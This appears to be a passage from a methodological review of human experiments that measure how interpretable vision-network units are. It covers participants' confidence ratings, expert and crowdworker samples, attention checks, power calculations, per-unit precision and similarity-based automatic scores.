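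In the online replication of Experiment I, crowdworkers with synthetic references seemed more confident than the laboratory participants and answered faster, even though they were right less often. One possible reason is that each crowdworker saw only one kind of reference, while the laboratory participants alternated between synthetic images and photographs. The photographs were much easier, which may partly explain why the laboratory participants reported low confidence with synthetic images. Confidence ratings from experiments with different designs are therefore not directly comparable.

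### Comparing accuracy at each rating

Psychologists use the term metacognition for people's ability to recognize when their own thinking has succeeded. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, discuss measures of how closely confidence follows accuracy from trial to trial. The simplest check is to calculate accuracy separately for each rating. In the following invented example, people give 300 answers with each of two kinds of reference, A and B:

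| Confidence rating | Answers with each kind | Correct with A | Correct with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not confident) | 100 | 55 | 75 |
| 2 (somewhat confident) | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 3 (very confident) | 100 | 95 | 75 |
| All | 300 | 225 (75%) | 225 (75%) |

Overall accuracy is 75% and mean confidence is 2 for both kinds of reference, but only people who use A know when they are right. If only 40 of the 100 most confident answers were correct, the references would be misleading, because people would do better by choosing the other option when they were most confident.

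Mean confidence can't show any of this, because it would rise if everyone using B gave higher ratings, even if those ratings were no more informative. *Building worlds of your own*, a 2026 article on metacognition, explains that raw ratings depend on both how well people can tell their correct answers from their mistakes and how high they tend to rate in general.

Fleming and Lau warn that ordinary correlation coefficients are also sensitive to such habits, and they review alternatives from signal detection theory. One common measure takes a random correct answer and a random wrong answer and asks how likely the correct one is to have the higher rating, with ties counting as half:

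$$A = P(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $c$ is the confidence rating. In the example, this gives 0.74 for references A and 0.5 for references B, which is what random ratings would give.

Researchers can also measure confidence without a rating scale. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, participants made two visual decisions and then chose the one they thought was more likely to be correct. Their sensitivity was higher for the decisions they chose. Researchers could ask for the same choice after every second trial in a two-choice experiment on units, and it would not matter whether someone was generally cautious or bold.

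### Confidence in the nine-network study

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared the accuracy of answers with confidence ratings of 1 and 3. With photographs as references, the more confident answers were more often correct for almost all of the nine networks. With synthetic references, this was true of two of the seven networks tested, "if at all". Participants were also more confident with photographs for every network.

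People who felt sure after looking at synthetic images were usually not much more likely to be right. This is worse than low accuracy alone, because participants couldn't tell which of their conclusions to trust.

Low accuracy might explain part of the result, however. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures and found that many depend strongly on how well people do the task. Signal detection theory shows why. Suppose that participants judge the strength of their own evidence perfectly, and give a rating of 3 to the strongest third of their answers and a rating of 1 to the weakest third. The expected accuracies are then:

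| Overall accuracy | Accuracy at rating 1 | Accuracy at rating 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 95% |
| 60% | 53% | 68% |

The gap is about half as large at the lower accuracy, even though these imaginary participants judge their evidence equally well in both cases. We should therefore expect a smaller gap with synthetic references.

But a gap of 15 points should still have been visible. The study collected 2,520 answers for each network and kind of reference. If those answers were split evenly among the three ratings, the difference in accuracy between ratings 1 and 3 would have a margin of error of only about 5 points. Low accuracy alone probably doesn't explain why most networks showed no clear difference.

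Another possible explanation is that the comparison combines answers from different people. If some participants rate nearly everything 3 and others rate nearly everything 1, the comparison mostly measures whether people who give high ratings are more accurate than people who give low ones. Each person might still rate their own correct answers higher than their incorrect ones. Comparing ratings within each participant would avoid this problem. Others could do this because the researchers have published the choice, rating and response time for every answer.

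The same data could help identify units that mislead people. A unit with an accuracy of 50% might leave participants unsure, or it might make half of them confidently right and the other half confidently wrong. But each unit has only about 30 answers for each kind of reference, and fewer at each rating, so only extreme cases would stand out.

### Asking whether an explanation is intuitive

In separate trials, Borowski and colleagues also asked participants to rate how intuitive a unit's synthetic images were as an explanation of photographs that strongly activate the unit. Participants saw both sets of images together and moved a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). Everyone rated the same three units, one each from a low, a middle and a high layer. The researchers chose units that looked interpretable, to allow the highest possible ratings.

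The average rating was nevertheless close to neutral. Individual ratings varied widely, so this average reflects disagreement among participants more than a shared neutral view. The 23 participants in Experiment II rated how intuitive the synthetic images seemed both before and after the main trials, in which they received feedback on every answer. Their ratings rose significantly for only one of the three units, in layer mixed4b, and the average improvement was small.

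The same people predicted activations well above chance with synthetic images, so images can help people who don't find them especially intuitive. But the three rated units did not appear in the main trials, so the experiment can't show whether people do better on units they find more intuitive. Borowski and colleagues point to similar results from Hase and Bansal, who studied explanations for models of text and tables. In that study, people's ratings of how helpful an explanation was varied greatly and did not predict how well they did with it.

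Some researchers still measure interpretability with ratings like these. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualizations of sparse autoencoder features and individual neurons and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each was interpretable. Recruiting outsiders reduces the risk that researchers will be generous to their own method. But someone who mistakes a fur detector for a dog-head detector would probably answer "Yes", and the task would not reveal the mistake.

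### Confident descriptions of the wrong thing

In the main experiments of *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants described sparse autoencoder features in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study measured how well each description fitted the images (plausibility) and how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement). Other participants tried to point to the feature in a new image. The table gives the average confidence for six vision transformers and their ranks on the three measures, where 1 is best.

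| Model | Confidence | Plausibility | Agreement | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 3.68 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| ViT-B | 3.61 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| CLIP | 3.51 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| ViT-S | 3.43 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DINOv3 | 3.41 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SigLIP | 3.38 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, but it ranked last or second to last on every measure. The researchers conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. They also show individual features that participants named confidently but inaccurately.

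All six average confidence ratings lie within 0.3 points of each other on a five-point scale, and DINOv2's is only 0.07 above ViT-B's. These differences are too small to conclude that DINOv2's features inspire unusual confidence. A safer conclusion is that people were no less confident about these features, even though they understood them poorly.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports weak positive correlations between confidence and both plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). These were probably calculated across individual descriptions or features, because the rank correlations across the six model averages in the table are different (0.26 and −0.20). So people may have had some sense of which of their descriptions were good, even though average confidence was a poor guide to which model was more interpretable. With only six models, a single one can also change the result a lot, and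 leaving out DINOv2 raises the rank correlation between confidence and plausibility from 0.26 to 0.70.

Confidence is more useful when combined with the other measures. If people disagree about a feature and are unsure of their descriptions, the feature is probably ambiguous. If they are sure but their descriptions fit poorly, they have probably misinterpreted it. Better reference images might help in both cases, but people would know they needed them only in the first.

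Mismatches like this are common in perception research. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev discusses many experiments in which one condition produces higher confidence than another but equal or lower accuracy. One proposed cause is positive evidence bias, a tendency to base confidence on the evidence for an answer and neglect the evidence against it. This could easily happen with units. Nine photographs of dogs strongly suggest that a unit responds to dogs, but people who see only strongly activating images never see a dog that leaves the unit inactive.

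### How feedback may affect the ratings

Participants in Experiments I and II and in the nine-network study learned after every trial whether they had been right, while those in the occlusion experiment received feedback only during practice. Feedback could affect participants' confidence ratings as well as their accuracy. Someone who repeatedly sees that their confident answers were wrong may become more cautious. Lay participants in Experiment II said that feedback had helped them learn new strategies.

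Evidence from simpler tasks suggests that feedback mainly changes people's habits. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom received feedback after every trial. Feedback reduced bias but did not improve people's sensitivity or their ability to tell their correct answers from their mistakes. Feedback could have a larger effect with units, because it can also teach people which resemblances matter.

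*Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* found that people combine feedback with their own sense of confidence when they judge their overall performance. Practice trials might have a similar influence. In the occlusion experiment, they were deliberately easy, and participants had to get a whole block right before continuing, which may have left them too confident when the harder trials began.

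Researchers could measure these effects by giving feedback to a random half of the participants and comparing the two groups' accuracy at each confidence rating. Feedback alone is not enough to make the ratings reliable. Participants in the nine-network study received it throughout, but with synthetic references their confidence poorly predicted whether they were right.

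## Who should take part, and how many answers are needed?

The scores in Experiment I came from ten specialists working in a darkened room. Comparing whole networks takes thousands of answers, and few people know how convolutional networks work, so later researchers hired lay people online. This is reasonable only if lay people do the task about as well as specialists and most of them pay attention.

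### Experts and lay people

Experiment II included 10 experts and 13 lay people. Borowski and colleagues counted people as experts if they knew or had worked with convolutional networks, and most of the experts also knew about feature visualization. Lay participants heard the simplified explanation about a computer program's "favorite images". Both groups then judged the same pictures.

The two groups' performance did not differ significantly (F(1,21) = 0.6, p = .44), although the researchers had expected the experts to do better. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and it is often around 1 or below when the groups do not really differ. Photographs helped both groups more than synthetic images did, and this advantage did not differ significantly between them (F(1,21) = 0.4, p = .53). The similarity between the groups is plausible, because people can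 know how networks work in general without knowing what a particular channel responds to.

Still, a p-value of .44 doesn't show that the groups are equal. It means that a difference at least this large would turn up 44% of the time if experts and lay people were equally good. With only 23 people, a real difference could easily stay hidden. For synthetic images in the standard display, the published margin of ± 4 points implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The difference between groups of 10 and 13 people would then have a standard error of

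$$10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{13}} \approx 4 \text{ points},$$

so it would be uncertain by 8 or 9 points either way.

The published test is more sensitive than this because it uses each person's answers from all four displays and both kinds of reference. But if people's overall scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the test would still miss a true expert advantage of 4 points more than half the time. To show that the groups are nearly equal, researchers would have to decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then test enough people to rule out anything larger. With a limit of 3 points and the same standard deviation, they would need roughly 50 people in each group.

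Borowski and colleagues also split the experts into three levels: people who knew about neural networks but not feature visualization, people who had read about it, and people who had used it. In Experiment I, participants with more expertise were less accurate with synthetic images, but in Experiment II they were more accurate. Some of these subgroups contained only one person, so the opposite trends are probably noise.

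Comparing experts with lay people rules out a very large advantage for experts, which is enough to justify recruiting lay people. But the lay participants in that comparison heard the task explained in person, whereas online participants get only written instructions.

### Moving the task online

Before their occlusion experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the main comparison of Experiment I on Amazon Mechanical Turk, simplifying it to suit short online tasks. Each person saw either photographs or synthetic images and answered one instruction trial, two practice trials, nine main trials and three catch trials. The main trials covered nine of the original 45 units. The researchers estimated from simulations that 130 people per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory. The 260 participants cost $447 in total.

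Photographs again helped more than synthetic images, and Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the setting doesn't influence the outcome. The setting didn't change which images helped more, but the gap was 10 points in the laboratory and 19 online (84% against 65%). Online scores were 8 points lower than laboratory scores for photographs and 17 points lower for synthetic images.

Carelessness would probably have lowered both scores, so it is not an obvious explanation for the wider gap. Another possible explanation is that laboratory participants saw every unit under both conditions, so they could use what they had learned from a unit's photographs when it came back with synthetic images. Online participants could not do this, and they also had much less practice, with nine main trials instead of 135.

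The large number of participants makes the result precise only for these nine units. If accuracy varies between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over nine random units has a standard error of 5 points, however many people take part.

In Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion experiment, the two first authors also did the whole task, to compare the crowdworkers with people who understood it and were trying. They scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, depending on the condition, so the crowdworkers' low scores were probably due more to the task's difficulty than to a lack of effort.

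This is a generous estimate of what experts can do, because the two authors had designed the task, had labelled the main object in each query image before they began, and saw the same pictures several times. Their average is also uncertain by about 5 points either way, because together they gave only 360 answers in each condition.

### Removing careless answers

Crowdworkers earn more per hour if they hurry, and nobody watches them work. In the study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only people from six English-speaking countries who had at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. As in the occlusion experiment, they then checked how each participant had behaved.

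| Check | Occlusion experiment (2021) | Nine networks (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice trials | All correct within 5 attempts | All correct within 3 attempts |
| Catch trials | At least 2 of 3 correct | At least 4 of 5 correct |
| Reading the instructions | At least 20 seconds | At least 15 seconds |
| Whole task | 90 to 900 seconds | 135 to 2,500 seconds |
| Side bias | At least one answer on each side | No more than 90% of answers on one side |

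(The time limits for the occlusion experiment were lower for people who saw no references. For 2023, the main text allows two attempts at the practice trials, while the appendix allows three.)

No single check is strict. Someone who clicks at random has a 19% chance of getting at least four of five catch trials right, and a 50% chance of getting at least two of three. Random clicking also satisfies the side-bias rule, which is meant to catch people who always click in the same place. The practice trials filter better, because a random clicker has only a 9% chance of getting five in a row right within three attempts. In the 2023 study, fewer than 2% of random clickers would pass both the practice and the catch trials.

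The checks work less well against people who lose interest partway through. Suppose someone guesses on half of the trials but gets every catch trial right when paying attention. They will get 75% of the catch trials right on average and have a 63% chance of passing. If they would score 80% on the main trials by paying attention throughout, they will score 65% instead, and the unit will look harder to understand than it is.

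In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 answers and kept 76,000 (57%) after their checks. Of the 57,310 they rejected, 10,570 were excluded only because the person had taken part before, which a technical fault had allowed. The other 46,740 failed at least one check of behaviour. They make up 38% of the 122,740 answers left when those excluded only for repeat participation are set aside.

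The laboratory experiments lost nothing. Participants in Experiment II missed 13 of 736 catch trials, and Borowski and colleagues kept everyone's data.

### Whose understanding do the scores measure?

Discarding this many answers changes the population that the scores describe. This would do little harm if the checks detected only inattention, but some also test ability. In the laboratory catch trials, people only had to spot a duplicate picture. But the 2023 study used easy trials that the researchers had picked by hand, so participants had to notice the resemblance that the researchers found obvious in order to pass. The practice trials were also hand-picked, and people who never got them all right could not continue.

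The checks therefore favour people who are good at the task. Suppose the people who pass score 80% and the 38% who fail would score 60%. The average for everyone would then be about 72%. Some of the 8-point difference would come from people who weren't trying, and researchers should exclude these people. The rest would come from people who tried but found the references confusing, and their failures are evidence about the references.

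Selecting participants this way is acceptable in an experiment that aims for the best possible performance, but it is less suitable for estimating how well people in general understand a network. The 2023 scores come from experienced crowdworkers in six countries who could already do easy versions of the task.

Selection can also distort comparisons. The practice trials used the same kind of reference as the main trials. If more people gave up or failed with synthetic images than with photographs, those who remained would be a more select group, and the measured gap between the two would be too small. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many people failed in each condition. Comparisons between networks are safer, as long as the practice and catch trials are about equally easy across networks.

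Other recruitment methods can lose fewer people. For the main experiments in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 native English speakers through Prolific, another site for paid online studies, and kept 377 of them (86%). Participants had to get all four catch trials and at least four of six practice trials right. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison with Mechanical Turk.

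### Why 63 people per network?

Zimmermann and colleagues set the size of the 2023 study in advance, using a pilot in which they and other members of their laboratory judged units from GoogLeNet and the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The two networks differed by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference this large, the smallest they considered important.

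A difference of 10 points is 0.67 standard deviations. They allowed a 1% risk of a false alarm in each test and wanted a 95% chance of detecting a real difference. A standard approximation for the number of units needed from each network is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_{\text{false alarm}} + z_{\text{detection}})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(2.58+1.64)^2}{0.67^2} \approx 80,$$

where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations and the two $z$ values come from the bell curve. The researchers used a test based on ranks, which does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. It needs slightly more data, and their software gave 86 units.

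They next chose 30 answers per unit, to keep the standard error of each unit's score below 10 points. Each participant would do 40 main trials. Longer sessions spread the fixed cost of instructions and practice over more answers, but bored participants might start to guess. These choices would require 86 × 30 / 40 = 64.5 people, so the researchers reduced the number of units to 84, which gives

$$\frac{84 \times 30}{40} = 63 \text{ people}$$

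and 2,520 answers for each network and kind of reference.

By the same calculation, if two networks really differed by 5 points, the study would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference, even at the 1% threshold. That threshold was meant for up to five tests, but comparing every pair of the nine networks takes 36. The researchers corrected for this, and the strictest threshold in their correction lowers the chance of detecting a 10-point difference from 95% to about 85%. The many non-significant differences between the networks are therefore good evidence against gaps much larger than 10 points, but weak evidence against gaps of 3 or 5 points.

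### How precise is one unit's score?

Thirty answers are not many for a single unit. If $p$ is the proportion correct and $k$ is the number of independent answers, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073,$$

or about 7 points for a unit that scores 80%. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 91%, so the unit could be one that people often get wrong or one that they find easy.

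The real uncertainty is larger because the 30 answers are not independent. They come from ten sets of images, each judged by three people. If one set contains a misleading query, all three people are likely to answer incorrectly. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the squared standard error by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per set and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same set.

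| Correlation within a set | Equivalent number of independent answers | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 7 points |
| 0.2 | 21 | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 points |
| 1 | 10 | 13 points |

Zimmermann and colleagues have not published this correlation for the 2023 data. In the occlusion experiment, accuracy varied considerably between image sets for the same unit, though some of that variation was chance because each set had five people. Thirty sets with one answer each would avoid the problem for the same wages and make the score depend less on a few photographs.

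### More units or more answers?

With a fixed budget, a researcher can test many units briefly or a few units thoroughly. The better choice depends on whether the aim is to score a network or its individual units.

For a network's average, there are two sources of error. The chosen units may be unrepresentative, and the answers about them are noisy. If $n$ is the number of units and $k$ the number of answers for each, the squared standard error is

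$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nk},$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the units' true scores and $\sigma_e$ measures the noise in a single answer. The total number of answers, $nk$, is fixed by the budget, so the second term stays the same however the answers are divided. The first term shrinks with every added unit. The most precise average therefore comes from asking about as many units as possible, even if each gets only one answer.

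The next table applies this to the 2,520 answers that the 2023 study collected for each network and kind of reference. It assumes an average score of 80%, true scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, and independent answers.

| Answers per unit | Units | Standard error of the network's average | Standard error for one unit at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 21 | 3.4 points | 4 points |
| 30 | 84 | 1.8 points | 7 points |
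| 10 | 252 | 1.2 points | 13 points |
| 3 | 840 | 0.9 points | 23 points |
| 1 | 2,520 | 0.8 points | 40 points |

With three answers per unit instead of 30, the same budget would have halved the uncertainty about each network. Most of that improvement comes from the first reductions below 30, and going from three answers to one adds little.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports a pilot that tested this with real data. Colin and colleagues collected judgments on 80 neurons of DINOv2, one of the vision transformers in their study, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the data and measured how much the average varied. The last column below assumes ten images per neuron and three answers per image, as in the 2023 study.

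| Sample | Standard deviation of the average | Answers used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all their answers | 2.9 points | 300 |
| 30 neurons, all their answers | 1.4 points | 900 |
| 60 neurons, all their answers | 0.6 points | 1,800 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 1 answer | 3.8 points | 80 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 3 answers | 2.8 points | 240 |
| 80 neurons, 10 images, 1 answer each | 0.8 points | 800 |

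Colin and colleagues conclude that adding units steadies the average faster than adding answers per unit. They note that 30 neurons gave a steadier average than three answers about each of 80 neurons. But this comparison is unfair if the assumption about the data is right, because the 30-neuron sample had nearly four times as many answers. Samples with similar numbers of answers support their conclusion better. With 800 or 900 answers, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for all 80 neurons and 1.4 for 30 neurons. With 240 or 300 answers, there was almost no difference.

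The figure of 0.6 points for 60 neurons also understates the error in estimating a score for DINOv2 as a whole. It measures how far the average of 60 neurons differs from the average of the 80 they came from, and the two groups overlap heavily. The results for 10 and 30 neurons suggest that scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points across neurons, so the average of a new random sample of 60 would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Colin and colleagues recognize that the 80 neurons are only a sample of a much larger population, and that more answers about the same 80 can't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

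In their main experiment on pointing to features, they collected 1,677 answers per model across 545 to 1,305 sparse autoencoder features, or between one and three answers for a typical feature. They chose the features that mattered most to the model's predictions on a fixed set of images, so the averages describe important features rather than all features.

One to three answers are almost useless for judging a single unit. Anyone who wants to find the units that people understand best, or to learn what makes some units easier than others, needs many answers about each. If two units have true scores of 90% and 80%, and each gets 30 independent answers, the worse unit will tie or beat the better one nearly one time in five. Having an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold would take about 200 answers per unit.

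Selecting the units with extreme scores makes the problem worse. The highest-scoring unit among 84 is probably good, but its score is probably also inflated by chance and will tend to fall in a second test. A researcher who wants to display the "most interpretable" units should choose them with one set of answers and report their scores from another.

### The released answers

Zimmermann and colleagues published their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the first dataset of its kind to cover several networks and more than one kind of reference. The first version, from July 2023, had more than 120,000 answers, and the final paper describes more than 130,000. The dataset covers 767 units in nine networks and includes the query and reference images. Answers that failed the quality checks are in a separate file, so other researchers can check whether different rules change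 the results.

The main purpose was to help researchers build automatic measures that predict how well people would do on a unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tried two simple predictors, expecting units to be easier if their responses were concentrated in one part of the image or if they responded to few images. Neither predicted the scores well. For the first, correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across the convolutional networks.

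Measures of how similar two images look did better. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used one to answer the trials for ResNet-50 and found that its choices matched people's in the early layers. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel reported a correlation of 0.80 between their automatic score and people's scores for individual units. They estimated that noise from having only 30 answers per unit would limit any predictor to about 0.82. Almost all the remaining error is therefore in the human scores, so the dataset can't show whether a better measure is possible. For averages over whole networks, where much of this noise cancels out, the correlation was 0.98.

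The researchers wanted an automatic measure because paying participants is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues spent about $12,000 on the 2023 study, including fees and the wages of people whose answers they rejected. They estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. That estimate may be too low, because the study cost about 16 cents for each answer that passed the checks, and at that rate 210,000 usable answers would cost about $33,000.

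A researcher needs to spend this much only to get a separate score for every unit. One answer about each of the 7,000 units would cost around $1,100 at the same rate, and would be enough to estimate GoogLeNet's average score to within about one percentage point.

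## Can people succeed by matching colours and textures?

A participant can choose correctly just by noticing which query looks more like the maximal references. This may take no knowledge of what drives the unit. If all nine references happen to be greenish, someone who always picks the greener query could get a perfect score, even if green has no effect on the unit.

To put this more precisely, let $R$ be the maximal references, $q^+$ the correct query and $q^-$ the wrong one. Someone who matches pictures succeeds whenever

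$$\text{resemblance}(q^+, R) > \text{resemblance}(q^-, R),$$

but the correct answer depends on a different comparison,

$$a(q^+) > a(q^-),$$

where $a$ is the unit's activation. Researchers choose the queries so that the second inequality always holds. If the first nearly always holds too, people can score close to 100% without knowing anything about $a$.

Matching pictures is a legitimate strategy, since the instructions more or less ask for it. Participants in *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) had to pick the query that shared "the same visual elements" as the maximal references. That paper is an earlier version of the study in which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues matched the categories of the references. In the occlusion experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues expected people to find what the references had in common and then look for it in the queries. Someone who does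 this carefully may well discover which feature activates the unit, but they would get the same score by matching on something that merely accompanies that feature.

### Feathers, birds or green backgrounds?

This invented trial is based on the feather unit from the study of nine networks. All nine maximal references show birds against green backgrounds, and the queries are a bird in a tree and a truck on a road. One participant thinks the unit detects feathers, another birds, and a third green backgrounds, but all three choose the bird. More trials of this kind would not distinguish these interpretations, because all three participants would keep answering correctly.

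To tell these participants apart, a researcher needs queries they would disagree about. The table shows how often people with each idea would choose correctly if the unit responds to feathers. The correct query comes first in each pair. A value of 50% means the person has to guess because neither picture fits their idea better.

| Query images | "Feathers" | "Birds" | "Green backgrounds" |
|---|---|---|---|
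| Bird in a leafy tree, truck on a road | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pink feather boa on a wooden floor, pink plastic flamingo on the same floor | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pink feather boa on a wooden floor, truck on a lawn | 100% | 50% | 0% |

On the two new pairs, people with the right idea would average 100% and everyone else 25%. If half the participants had the right idea, the average score would be 100% on the ordinary trial but about 63% on the new pairs.

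The correct answers must still come from the network. Before using the boa and the flamingo, the researcher would have to run both photographs through it and check that the boa activates the unit more. If the flamingo activates the unit more, the researcher's idea was wrong, and the unit probably responds to something about the shape of a bird.

Making such pairs takes more work than the standard procedure, which automatically ranks the images in a dataset and selects the top ones. The researcher needs some idea of what the unit might respond to, which is hardest to form for the units that people understand least. Suitable pictures may also be rare in the dataset.

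### What participants looked for

In interviews after Borowski and colleagues' experiment, participants commonly mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations, small local structures and small objects. All of these except the objects are aspects of appearance. Most participants also said they had changed their strategy during the experiment. Four reported that their first "gut feeling" about synthetic images was more reliable, which suggests that they did better by comparing overall impressions than by working out what the unit detects.

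Many of the correct answers surprised the researchers, which fits the idea that participants matched colours and textures. If specialists cannot see why an answer is right, the participant may have noticed a resemblance that they missed. Some of these answers must also have been lucky, because people who guess still get about half of their trials right.

However, interviews are weak evidence of people's strategies. People often can't explain how they judge pictures, and these participants described a whole experiment rather than individual trials. Many units, especially in the lower layers, respond to colours and stripes, so a participant who looked for colours may have been right to do so.

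### A program that compares pictures

If people could solve the trials by resemblance alone, high scores would be weaker evidence of understanding. The automatic score that Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2024 offers a way to check this. To compute it, a program does the two-choice task by comparing pictures, without receiving the unit's activations. The program measures how similar two images look using DreamSim, which combines several image models adjusted to agree with people's judgements of similarity.

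For each query $q$, the program calculates the average similarity $f$ between the query and the nine images in a set of references:

$$s(q,R) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{r \in R} f(q,r).$$

It then works out how much more each query resembles the maximal references than the minimal ones, and subtracts the result for the wrong query from the result for the correct one:

$$D = \big[s(q^+,R_{\max}) - s(q^+,R_{\min})\big] - \big[s(q^-,R_{\max}) - s(q^-,R_{\min})\big].$$

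An S-shaped function converts $D$ into a probability of choosing correctly, which is 50% when $D$ is zero. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 trials. The formula has one adjustable number, which sets how steeply the probability rises, and the researchers fitted it to people's scores for 5% of the units. (The published formula multiplies $D$ by this number, 0.16, but then no probability could exceed about 65%, and the published scores reach 99%. The program probably divides by it instead.)

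For example, suppose the correct query has an average similarity of 0.5 with the maximal references and 0.3 with the minimal ones, while the wrong query averages 0.3 with both. Then $D$ is 0.2, and dividing it by 0.16 gives a probability of 78%. The probability is also 78% if the correct query averages 0.3 with both sets and the wrong query averages 0.5 with the minimal references and 0.3 with the maximal ones. The program can therefore succeed by elimination as well as by matching, and its score does not distinguish between them.

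The program's scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to predict scores for units that nobody had tested. In each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest predicted scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high scores averaged 99% in both networks, and the low scores averaged 63% in GoogLeNet and 59% in ResNet-50. They then tested 236 crowdworkers on these units. People did best on the units with high predicted scores and worst on those with low ones, and scores for randomly chosen units from the earlier study fell in between. The correlation in the new data was 0.85, though choosing units from the extremes tends to raise a correlation.

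### Which kind of resemblance?

DreamSim responds to much more than colour and texture, so its success does not show that people rely on those in particular. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a workshop version of the same study, compared it with two older measures of similarity:

| Measure | Networks it uses | Correlation for single units | Correlation for network averages |
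|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | AlexNet | about 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | VGG16 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | Several newer models, trained on larger datasets | 0.80 | 0.98 |

All three measures do equally well for network averages, but this is a fairly easy test. The researchers ran two of the nine networks in several settings, which gave 14 conditions to compare. These settings presumably include the less extreme queries, which made the task harder for people. Those trials would also be harder for any reasonable measure, so part of the near-perfect correlation may have little to do with differences between networks.

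The measures differ more for single units. DISTS, designed to compare texture as well as structure, does better than LPIPS, and DreamSim does better still. This suggests that people's scores depend partly on similarities that the older measures miss, such as showing the same kind of object. But DreamSim also uses more models and more training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of its advantages mattered. All three measures also use networks that have learned to recognize objects, so none of them measures only colour and texture.

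### Do people do what the program does?

The correlation of 0.80 is about as high as the noise in people's scores allows, so a researcher can predict nearly all the variation in units' scores that isn't noise by comparing the pictures in their trials. A high score therefore does not by itself show that people learned anything about a unit beyond what its pictures have in common.

People and the program could find the same units difficult even if they solve the trials in different ways. If a unit's maximal references have little in common, the program finds no clear resemblance, and a person trying to work out what the unit detects finds no clear feature. Both would score badly on this unit and well on one whose references all show striped fur.

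The program also draws on a great deal of general information about images. If DreamSim's models represent feathers, the program will tend to treat two pictures with feathers as similar, and it may choose correctly for much the same reason as a person who recognizes the feathers. Its success shows that people do not need to know anything about the network, though they may still need to recognize the right feature in the pictures.

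### Colour in an untrained network

Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to calculate the average score of a ResNet-50's units after each of 100 training passes through ImageNet. The average was already above 50% before training, when the weights were random. The pictures that most strongly activated these untrained units suggested that their responses depended heavily on colour.

After one pass through the data, the average score had risen to about 93%. It then declined for the rest of training, while the network became better at classifying photographs. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes because these give quick improvements. For example, a blue image is slightly more likely to show a fish. Later training replaces these simple detectors with more complex ones that people find harder to interpret.

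People did not take part in this test, but if they had scored as well as the program did on the untrained network, they would have done so by matching colours. They would also have been right about the units, because a filter with random weights can respond to colour as reliably as a trained one. However, they would not have discovered anything that the network had learned. A person can therefore score highly by correctly understanding a unit that does nothing useful.

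### Matching by meaning

People can also take a shortcut by recognizing what the pictures show. In the trial from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* in which the unit is obviously not a corn detector, a participant who recognizes corn, whatever its colour, can solve the task by elimination. Similarly, if the maximal references all show dogs and only one query does, a participant can choose correctly by looking for a dog, even if the unit responds to fur or floppy ears.

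*Local vs distributed representations* attributes this problem to the variety of photographs in ImageNet. If a unit responds to fish scales, its maximal references will show fish and its minimal references will usually show something else. The two sets then differ in category as well as in the feature the unit responds to.

Colin and colleagues tried to remove this difference in their category-matched experiment. They could match at least some trials for every unit but one, moving up as many as three steps in WordNet when narrower categories had too few photographs.

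A trial needs ten weakly activating photographs, nine as minimal references and one as the wrong query, so the matching probably covered the wrong query too. If so, participants usually could not have found the answer just by noticing that one query was a bird. Their accuracy still fell by less than 3 points.

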